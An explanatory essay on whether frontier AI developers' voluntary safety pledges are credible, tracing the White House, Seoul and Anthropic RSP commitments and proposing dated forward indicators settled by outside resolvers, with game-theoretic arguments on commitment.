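# Making AI developers' safety commitments credible with forward indicators that outsiders can settle

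## What is a forward indicator for a safety pledge?

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Much of what outsiders know about how these companies plan to handle their models' dangers comes from safety pledges. A safety pledge is a developer's public, voluntary statement that it will take, or refrain from, some action to reduce risk from its AI systems. For example, a developer might pledge to test a model before release, or to hold it back if the tests go badly.

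A developer can rewrite its own safety pledge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's main safety policy since September 2023 in its index *Published company policies*. The ninth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. A new version can be an improvement, and a company should be free to act on what it learns about risk. But anyone deciding today how far to trust a pledge has to guess which parts will remain, and often has no agreed way to tell later whether the company kept it.

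A forward indicator is a statement about a future event or measurement, with a date and a test, that someone can later judge true or false. One possible way to make safety pledges credible is to attach at least one indicator to each pledge and have a party independent of the developer judge the indicators.

### How the pledges developed

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run a model), to reward people who report flaws, and to publish reports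 on what new models can and cannot do. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding rules.

As Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), the text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. On a literal reading, a company could find a serious danger in testing, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its word.

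The next round of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. Sixteen organizations signed them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and "in the extreme" the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) states that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but does not specify who should assess this. The signatories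 agreed to explain how, "if at all", outside parties help check that they follow their own frameworks, and they may change their approaches if they give public reasons.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish frontier safety policies, which describe how a developer will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before Seoul. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve described how the company would update the policy.

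These documents have since gained a role in law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one from its signatories. Developers covered by the California law must set thresholds but can choose what they are, so their policies are voluntary mainly in content.

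### If-then commitments

Many of these policies are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if Y isn't ready.

In Karnofsky's detailed example, the triggering capability, or tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. If a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor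 keep it.

People who disagree about when the tripwire will be reached can still agree on the rule, which is part of its appeal. Someone who thinks the tripwire will be reached next year can expect safeguards then, and someone who thinks it will never be reached can expect the rule to require little beyond testing.

The "if" is hard to observe. The decisive experiment would ask novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group, but nobody can run it. Testers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these probably lacks the tripwire ability, but one that does well may lack it too. Karnofsky proposed a buffer, so that safeguards are required when tests show a model getting close to that ability.

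Anthropic's experience suggests how wide the uncertain zone can be. In May 2025 the company switched on its third tier of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that looks precise can still depend on judgment, and so far the developer has usually made that judgment.

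If-then commitments also have no set date. The condition may be met next month or never, and until it is, the public learns nothing about whether the developer would keep its promise.

### Values, forecasts, goals and commitments

Readers of safety policies have to work out what kind of statement they are reading. Suppose a developer wants to tell the public about outside testing.

It could state a value: "We take independent testing seriously." Hardly anything that happens later could prove this false.

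A developer could make a forecast such as "We think there is an 80% chance that outside experts will test every model we release in 2027 before it goes on sale." If the forecast turns out wrong, the developer has not broken a promise.

A developer could set a goal: "We aim to have outside experts test every model we release in 2027 before it goes on sale." This obliges the developer to try. If it misses the goal, whether it deserves blame depends on how hard it tried, which outsiders can rarely see.

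Or it could make a binding commitment: "We will not sell any new model in 2027 until outside experts have tested it." If an untested model goes on sale, the developer has breached the commitment, whatever its reasons. "Binding" describes the freedom that the speaker claims to give up. Whether a court would enforce the promise is a separate matter. (Central bankers draw a similar line between "Delphic" guidance, which predicts, and "Odyssean" guidance, which promises.)

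Real policies blur these categories. *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.1 (2025), an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This reads like a binding commitment, but the policy also contained an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions, and the company could always revise the text.

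In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the language that implied a pause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the new text separates safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do, recommendations for the whole industry, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that the company expressly calls non-binding. They think the separation makes sense, though they would have liked more unconditional safeguards.

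Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly that more than a dozen times, and called the change a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz also criticized the new labels, writing "We need new words for things" and objecting that the remaining "commitments" were too soft to deserve the name.

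A forward indicator does not remove the need for those words. It can accompany a forecast, a goal or a commitment, and it specifies what would make the statement true but not what the developer owes if the statement turns out false. Adding a precise indicator to a goal does not make it a commitment, so a developer that publishes an indicator should state which kind of statement it accompanies.

### The parts of an indicator

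An indicator needs a quantity, a threshold, a date, a source of evidence and a resolver. The resolver is the party that judges whether the indicator came true, using criteria fixed in advance. This judgment is called the resolution. An outside resolver is independent of the developer.

Under the first White House commitment, a company was to have a detailed red-teaming program that drew on "independent domain experts" for every major release of a covered model. An outsider would have trouble checking this. It is unclear whether a paid consultant counts as independent, or whether a single phone call counts as drawing on an expert, and a company could avoid the requirement by calling a release minor. The table turns the pledge into a hypothetical indicator for 2027.

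| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the resolver counts | The share of the developer's new public models that had at least 15 working days of testing for biological and cyber misuse, before release, by an organization with no financial stake in the developer |
| Threshold | Which values make the statement true | 100% |
| Date | When the count stops and the judgment falls due | Releases from January 1 to December 31, 2027; judgment by March 1, 2028 |
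| Source of evidence | Which records the resolver uses | Signed statements from the testers giving their dates of access, compared with the developer's public release notes |
| Resolver | Who judges | An audit firm named in advance, which the developer cannot replace before the judgment |

Two people working independently from the same records should now reach the same answer. But the indicator is narrower than the original pledge, which was vague but at least implied that the testing would be done well. Fifteen days of careless testing would satisfy the indicator. A single indicator will rarely cover everything a pledge was meant to achieve.

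Risk managers already use something close to a forward indicator. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers pair a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for how dangerous a model is, with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. A forward indicator adds a date and an outside judge to this kind of numerical if-then commitment.

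### The proposal

Under the proposal, a developer would publish at least one forward indicator for each safety pledge, name an outside resolver, and not change the indicator's wording until the resolver has ruled. If the developer withdrew an indicator early, the withdrawal would go on the public record along with the hits and misses.

No one appears to have published this scheme as a whole, but its parts exist separately. If-then commitments supply the conditions, and risk management supplies the paired measures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) supplies dates. For example, it sets a target of January 1, 2027 for a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human involvement. However, Anthropic both sets these goals and decides whether it has met them.

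Forecasting platforms already have a practice of settling questions about the future against stated criteria. Metaculus, in *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement...* (2023), asked its users whether at least three leading developers would jointly commit, before 2026, to constrain what their AI could do. The question had a count, a threshold and a deadline. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts?*, came closer to a forward indicator for a safety pledge by considering a forecast question on whether developers would renege on their explicit safety commitments. In both cases outsiders were asking about the companies, whereas the proposal would have the companies make the statements about themselves.

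The scheme could help in three ways, and it could succeed at one and fail at the others.

**Detecting a breach.** Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria follow a framework whose lead author also co-wrote the paper, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the policy wording it documents. That wording includes phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and thresholds that depend on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. The paper concludes that such vagueness makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored sixteen companies on the 2023 pledges, recommends clear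 definitions and public verification. In July 2026, after several rounds of policy revisions, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that updated policies sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

Clearer wording would also need someone to apply it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that no forum can make developers justify their safety decisions. A resolver would fill only a small part of that gap, since it could declare an indicator false but could not demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

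Frequent dated indicators would help the public learn how reliable a developer is. A promise to pause in an emergency gives the public perhaps one observation, during the emergency itself, while frequent indicators would give many. Suppose a developer publishes twenty and rates each 80% likely to come true. If its estimates are well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the results, and the outcomes are independent, about sixteen should come true. Bad luck alone would produce fourteen or fewer about one time in five, so a score of fourteen would be weak evidence against the estimates. It would produce ten or fewer only about three times in a thousand, so a reader who saw that score could fairly conclude that the developer overrates itself. In practice, the outcomes would often move together, because one security crisis can delay half the list, so a bad year would be weaker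 evidence than these figures imply. A good record on small, routine indicators may also be poor evidence of how a company would behave when keeping its word required a large sacrifice.

Forward indicators can help a company plan better. Karnofsky argued in his 2024 primer that a company with an if-then commitment could work backward from its own predictions. If it expects tripwire capabilities in a certain number of years, it knows when its safeguards must be ready. Companies normally keep those predictions private. Publishing them as indicators would put a date on the preparation and show outsiders the forecast behind it.

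Karnofsky's later account of Anthropic offers some support. He credits the old policy with making the company's models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden answers) on weapons topics, which needed cooperation from departments with other priorities. But this is testimony from someone who helped design the policy, and the reader who objected to the revision doubted that the defenses would do more than slightly delay a serious attacker.

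According to the same account, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed a threshold when the old policy attached a drastic consequence to crossing it. He now thinks public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. An outside resolver would decide whether the company had met its targets, but the company would still choose which indicators to publish, and managers who fear publicly missing a target can choose easy ones.

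## How well have AI developers kept their safety pledges?

Since 2023, AI developers have kept many of their safety pledges at least in part. Their failures fall into three groups: pledges too vague to judge, clear pledges that developers missed, and pledges they rewrote before the due date.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The eight White House commitments of 2023 came with no test of whether a company had met them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues later created one by dividing the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per commitment. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.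 Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every indicator and supported each score with a source and a quotation. All four then resolved the disagreements.

On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Part of that gap is unfair to the low scorers, because the same commitments applied to companies that mostly don't build frontier models. For example, a company with no important model weights of its own has little reason to describe how it protects them.

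Third-party reporting, meaning rewards for outsiders who find flaws, averaged 34%, and half the companies scored zero. That is odd, since a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them. Security for model weights scored even lower. The paper gives its average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it describes are consistent only with 17%. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The highest average, 92% for marking and tracing AI-made audio and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models got those points by default.

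Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so these percentages are not the share of promises kept. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate document. A company with a strict but secret insider-threat program would score zero for it, and secrecy may be sensible there. Other scores are probably too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies got the point for describing what their models can do, which they would presumably do anyway to sell the models.

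Before they discussed their scores, the two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgments, or almost a quarter. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would differ half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, what counts as "empowering" a trust and safety team. When a yes-or-no test is written years after the pledge, the scorer still has to decide what the company promised. The scorer would not have to do this if the developer published the test with the pledge.

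### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A number does not make a pledge easy to judge if nobody knows what it is a percentage of. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. (Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialized chips.)

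In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its share of compute had never come close to 20%.

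These accounts suggest that OpenAI was not keeping its pledge, but outsiders cannot show it because OpenAI never published the baseline. "Secured to date" could mean the chips OpenAI was using in July 2023, or it could include chips on order for later years. The company also did not explain whether the team would get its share evenly over time or mostly at the end, or whether safety research by other teams would count.

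The baseline also affects how generous the pledge was. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and then used 1,000 over the next four years. It could keep the pledge with 20 units, or 2% of what it used. A reader who remembered only "20% of OpenAI's computing power" would expect 200.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time if the pledge is read literally. It could have avoided most of this confusion by giving an auditor a figure in chip-hours, a minimum for each year and a definition of the work that counts. The auditor could have kept the figures confidential and published only whether OpenAI had met them.

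### Missed deadlines and missed tests

xAI's lapse was much easier to judge. The company signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025, around the time of the follow-up summit in Paris, it published a draft safety policy. It said that it planned to release a revised version within three months, which put the deadline at May 10. No revised version appeared. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, pointed this out, and TechCrunch reported it a few days after the deadline. xAI published the new policy in August, about three months late.

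Anyone could check whether xAI had released a revised policy by the May 10 deadline, but an indicator that covered only this could have come true even if the new policy was worse in many respects. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared the February and August texts commitment by commitment and found that xAI had weakened 17 commitments, strengthened ten and added seven. The weakened commitments included one to have outsiders test its safeguards.

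Anthropic's best-documented misses are ones that it reported itself. The company keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the entry for October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the sample tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment.
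- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting the model reason step by step.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. The weak tests are more worrying than the late ones, because an if-then commitment only works if the company notices when a model reaches the dangerous ability, and a test that doesn't draw out everything the model can do may miss it. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the weak tests without Anthropic's own records, so the company deserves credit for disclosing them.

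Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by relaxing the rule. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same day, extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic's explanation was that rushing tests makes them worse, which is plausible. But a reader who checked the company's later conduct only against the new version would not learn that it had missed the old limit.

### How developers rewrite their policies

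Zhu measured how often AI developers change their safety policies without telling readers, by tracing commitments across twelve pairs of successive policy versions from seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

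Companies published some account of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. In these accounts, the companies gave no indication of 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general area but didn't explain what had changed or in which direction. The share of "silent" changes is therefore 30% or 64%, depending on whether vague mentions count as disclosure. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of those revisions.

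Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments loosened them, by weakening them, removing them, or moving them out of the policy. On the stricter count, companies said nothing about 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. The 75% figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. When those are included, loosening accounts for just under half of all material changes.

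The direction of the changes is more certain than the exact rates at which they went unannounced. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding and most of the checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They largely agreed with the original coding about which changes were material, but often disagreed about whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced". Their totals still pointed in the same direction. Zhu also stresses that an unannounced change doesn't prove an intent to hide it, since changelog writers tend to describe the themes of a revision and skip the details.

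Some of those details are just what an outside judge would need. Google DeepMind's policy once described a threshold for models that speed up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", which an outsider could at least have tried to measure. The next version had only "historical rates", though the company's announcement described the thresholds as sharper. OpenAI's first policy committed the company to continue enabling outside research and government access. The second made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change.

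Developers have reversed some restrictions much more openly. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes, but it does not require them to list each change. Zhu proposes requiring such a list and points out that a redline (a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts) would suffice. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for its largest.

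### From version 1 to version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In the largest revision, version 3.0, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. The table draws on Anthropic's own history of the policy and on the analysis by Williams and Freund.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Anthropic commits to pause if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place before its models reach the next danger level. It may loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. |
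| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Anthropic may also lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs and splits its threshold for automated AI research into two. |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third tier of security, ASL-3, has to stop. |
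| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops the commitment to pause. It moves several demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and adds regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of non-binding goals. |

Version 2.2 was a small revision, but it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later the same month.

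Version 3.0 changed what Anthropic would do in future but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead, or strong evidence that every other leading developer was taking robust precautions. If competitors are proceeding with weaker protections, it "will not necessarily delay", according to the policy text quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*.

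### Honest correction or broken promise?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old approach had not worked as hoped. Its tests were inconclusive, which left it with only weak evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, and governments had moved slowly. It also argued that one company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for more capable models, citing a report by the think tank RAND that judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

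Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic could have kept its word and paused, but it believed this would let less careful companies take the lead. It could also have kept the pledge on paper and used the escape clause when the time came, but then it would have had a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the pledge and explaining why, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. Their first reaction was negative, though, and they accept that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

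Mowshowitz sees the revision as Anthropic going back on commitments that others had relied on. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak. It starts to constrain a company when models become dangerous and competitors are close behind, and critics argue that a company that withdraws the promise at that point was never committed to it. Anthropic now promises instead to argue well for the safety of its models, but Mowshowitz objects that the company itself decides "what is a good argument."

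The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, worries about the effect on other companies. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Williams and Freund partly share this concern because many companies modeled their policies on Anthropic's.

The timing gives the critics some support. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. This document would identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks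 later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the requirement. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, which is much further off.

Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published a report for Opus 4.6 on the same day. The new Risk Reports cover similar topics, but the company can conclude in one that the danger is high and still proceed.

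Defenders also point out that the old pledge had an escape clause, so it was never unconditional. That argument is stronger for the 2024 text than for the 2023 one, in which the exception covered an extreme emergency. Anthropic later widened the exception to cover ordinary competition. Someone who read the policy in 2023 had good reason to expect the company to pause.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the pledge was for. Version 3.0 is probably a more accurate account of what Anthropic would do than the text it replaced, which is an improvement if the pledge was meant to inform the public. But if it was meant to make Anthropic do something it would later prefer not to do, it failed, and a candid explanation does not change that. Outsiders never saw whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge, because the company withdrew it before any event had clearly triggered it.

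### The November 2026 statement

The dispute resumed on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, when CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the danger, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS's accompanying announcement pointed to the February removal of the commitment to pause. CAIS also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

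*AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development. The range of signers shows that many different people trust the company's word less than they used to. However, their signatures are not evidence that it broke a particular pledge, and some of the signers run or helped found other AI companies.

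Anthropic made only some of the changes in that revision quietly. It explained the removal of the commitment to pause at length on the day it happened. But its account gave no sign of 27 of the 86 material changes that Zhu counted, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of further abilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

Less than two weeks after the statement, Anthropic slowed down, though no pledge required it to. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He argued for slowing AI development but called a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

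Defenders of version 3.0 can fairly cite the delay as evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without having promised to. The evidence is modest because six weeks is short and the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. There is also no public test for when the delay should end. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), so the decision remains with the company.

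Anthropic also said it would try out a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Outsiders could check whether it waited if the company defined "significantly more powerful" in advance and published the dates on which it finished each model and first used it to help build a successor.

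## When should a breakable promise be believed?

A developer can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. Outsiders who can foresee that reason have grounds to doubt even a sincere promise from the start.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defenses. But once houses exist, building the defenses is the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying.

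The government makes no mistake at any step. It loses because, by the time it has to decide, people have already acted on what they expected it to do.

Until then, as the economist Stanley Fischer (1988) recounts, the case for fixed rules had looked weak, because a policymaker who was free to choose could always choose whatever the rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott showed what this overlooks. A free policymaker can copy the rule's actions but can't make people expect them. (Central banks face the same problem when they make promises about interest rates.)

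Suppose that in January an AI developer promises not to release its next model until outside testers have had it for three months. The promise immediately persuades cautious customers to sign contracts and makes legislators feel less need to act. In June, with the testing half done, a rival launches a comparable model. The developer already has its contracts, and each further week of waiting loses new customers to the rival. Unless breaking the promise would itself hurt the developer, releasing early is now the better choice. Anyone who had foreseen this in January would have discounted the promise.

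This can happen even if the rival's launch is no surprise. Everyone might have expected it in January, and the developer would still have gained first by promising to wait and then by not waiting. A developer might instead learn something new, such as that the planned tests are worthless, which can be a good reason to change its plan. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two cases apart, because a developer that just wants to sell its model can also claim to have learned something.

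A developer can therefore benefit from losing some of its freedom. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a majority of workers who vote for a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth. People save more when they know their savings are safe, and wages rise as a result. In the same way, a developer's promise would be more valuable to customers and legislators if the developer could not easily break it.

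### Why words alone can be uninformative

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a listener can believe such a statement, using the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only when her ability is high, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even when it is low, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

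A promise to delay a release is more like the second case. A developer gains from being believed whether it would really wait or would release as soon as a rival did, so both kinds of developer will make the promise.

Many situations fall in between, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed them in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while outsiders consider every value equally likely. The developer wants them to overrate the model's safety by 0.1, but not by much more, because customers would then use the model where it fails.

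Precise claims won't work, because readers would subtract 0.1 from any number the developer gave, so the developer would add another 0.1, and so on. But in the standard version of the model, where the harm from a wrong belief grows with the square of the error, two vague claims can work, "less safe" for anything below 0.3 and "safer" for anything above. Readers who hear "less safe" will guess 0.15, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "safer" will guess 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.2 would like readers to believe 0.3. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the developer truthfully says "less safe". If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even these two categories would stop working.

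This suggests another explanation for the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in safety policies. Some of it may be carelessness or evasion, but developers may also be vague because readers wouldn't believe anything more precise without a way to check it. If so, more precise wording would help little unless someone also verified the commitments.

The theory probably overstates how often people lie, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range, with statements that cannot be false at the other. In between are statements that a speaker can make falsely only by losing something. An indicator with an outside resolver is meant to turn a safety pledge into one of these.

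### Four kinds of costly signal

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how the difficulty of sending a signal can make a claim believable. An employer can learn something about applicants' ability from a degree, even one that teaches nothing useful, if getting it is so much harder for less able people that they don't find it worthwhile.

James Fearon brought the idea to international relations in 1997 and distinguished two kinds of signal, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The examples in the table are adapted to a pledge to delay a release.

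| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes. The sender pays only if it breaks the promise. | The chief executive promises the delay publicly, and the company loses trust if it releases early. |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | The company builds an expensive testing facility. |
| Installment costs | Later, often in stages | No | The company pays every year for outsiders to check how it uses its chips. |
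| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes. The sender recovers some or all of the cost if it keeps the promise. | The company deposits money with a third party, which returns it after the delay. |

CSET defines costly signals in general as ones whose sender loses something by backing down. That fits tied hands well, but it doesn't fit a testing facility, which the company has paid for whether or not it keeps its word. The facility may show that the company cares about testing, but it does not make an early release less tempting when a rival launches.

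*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about states. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that sunk and installment costs fail because an aggressive state would gain even more from being trusted than a restrained one would, and so would accept those costs too. Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising because they make breaking the promise more damaging to the state that made it.

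The same problem arises with an installment cost that CSET gives as an example, Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first Claude model until another company had put out a similar product. The delay was evidence of Anthropic's priorities at the time, but it did not change what the company would gain or lose by rushing a later model. Anthropic may also get new leaders or owners with different priorities.

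Quek tested how people react to the four signals in an online experiment with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. For three of the signals, a high cost made the threat more believable than no cost, but a low cost did not. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. This is weak evidence about AI companies, since participants were judging an imaginary country's threat and not a promise of restraint. But it gives some reason to doubt that small penalties would make a promise more believable, unless they are reducible, like a deposit.

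### A condition for keeping a pledge

Suppose that a developer would gain g by breaking a pledge, that outsiders would detect the breach with probability p, and that the developer would lose L if they did. Breaking the pledge is then worth g − p × L on average, compared with zero for keeping it. The developer keeps the pledge when

g ≤ p × L.

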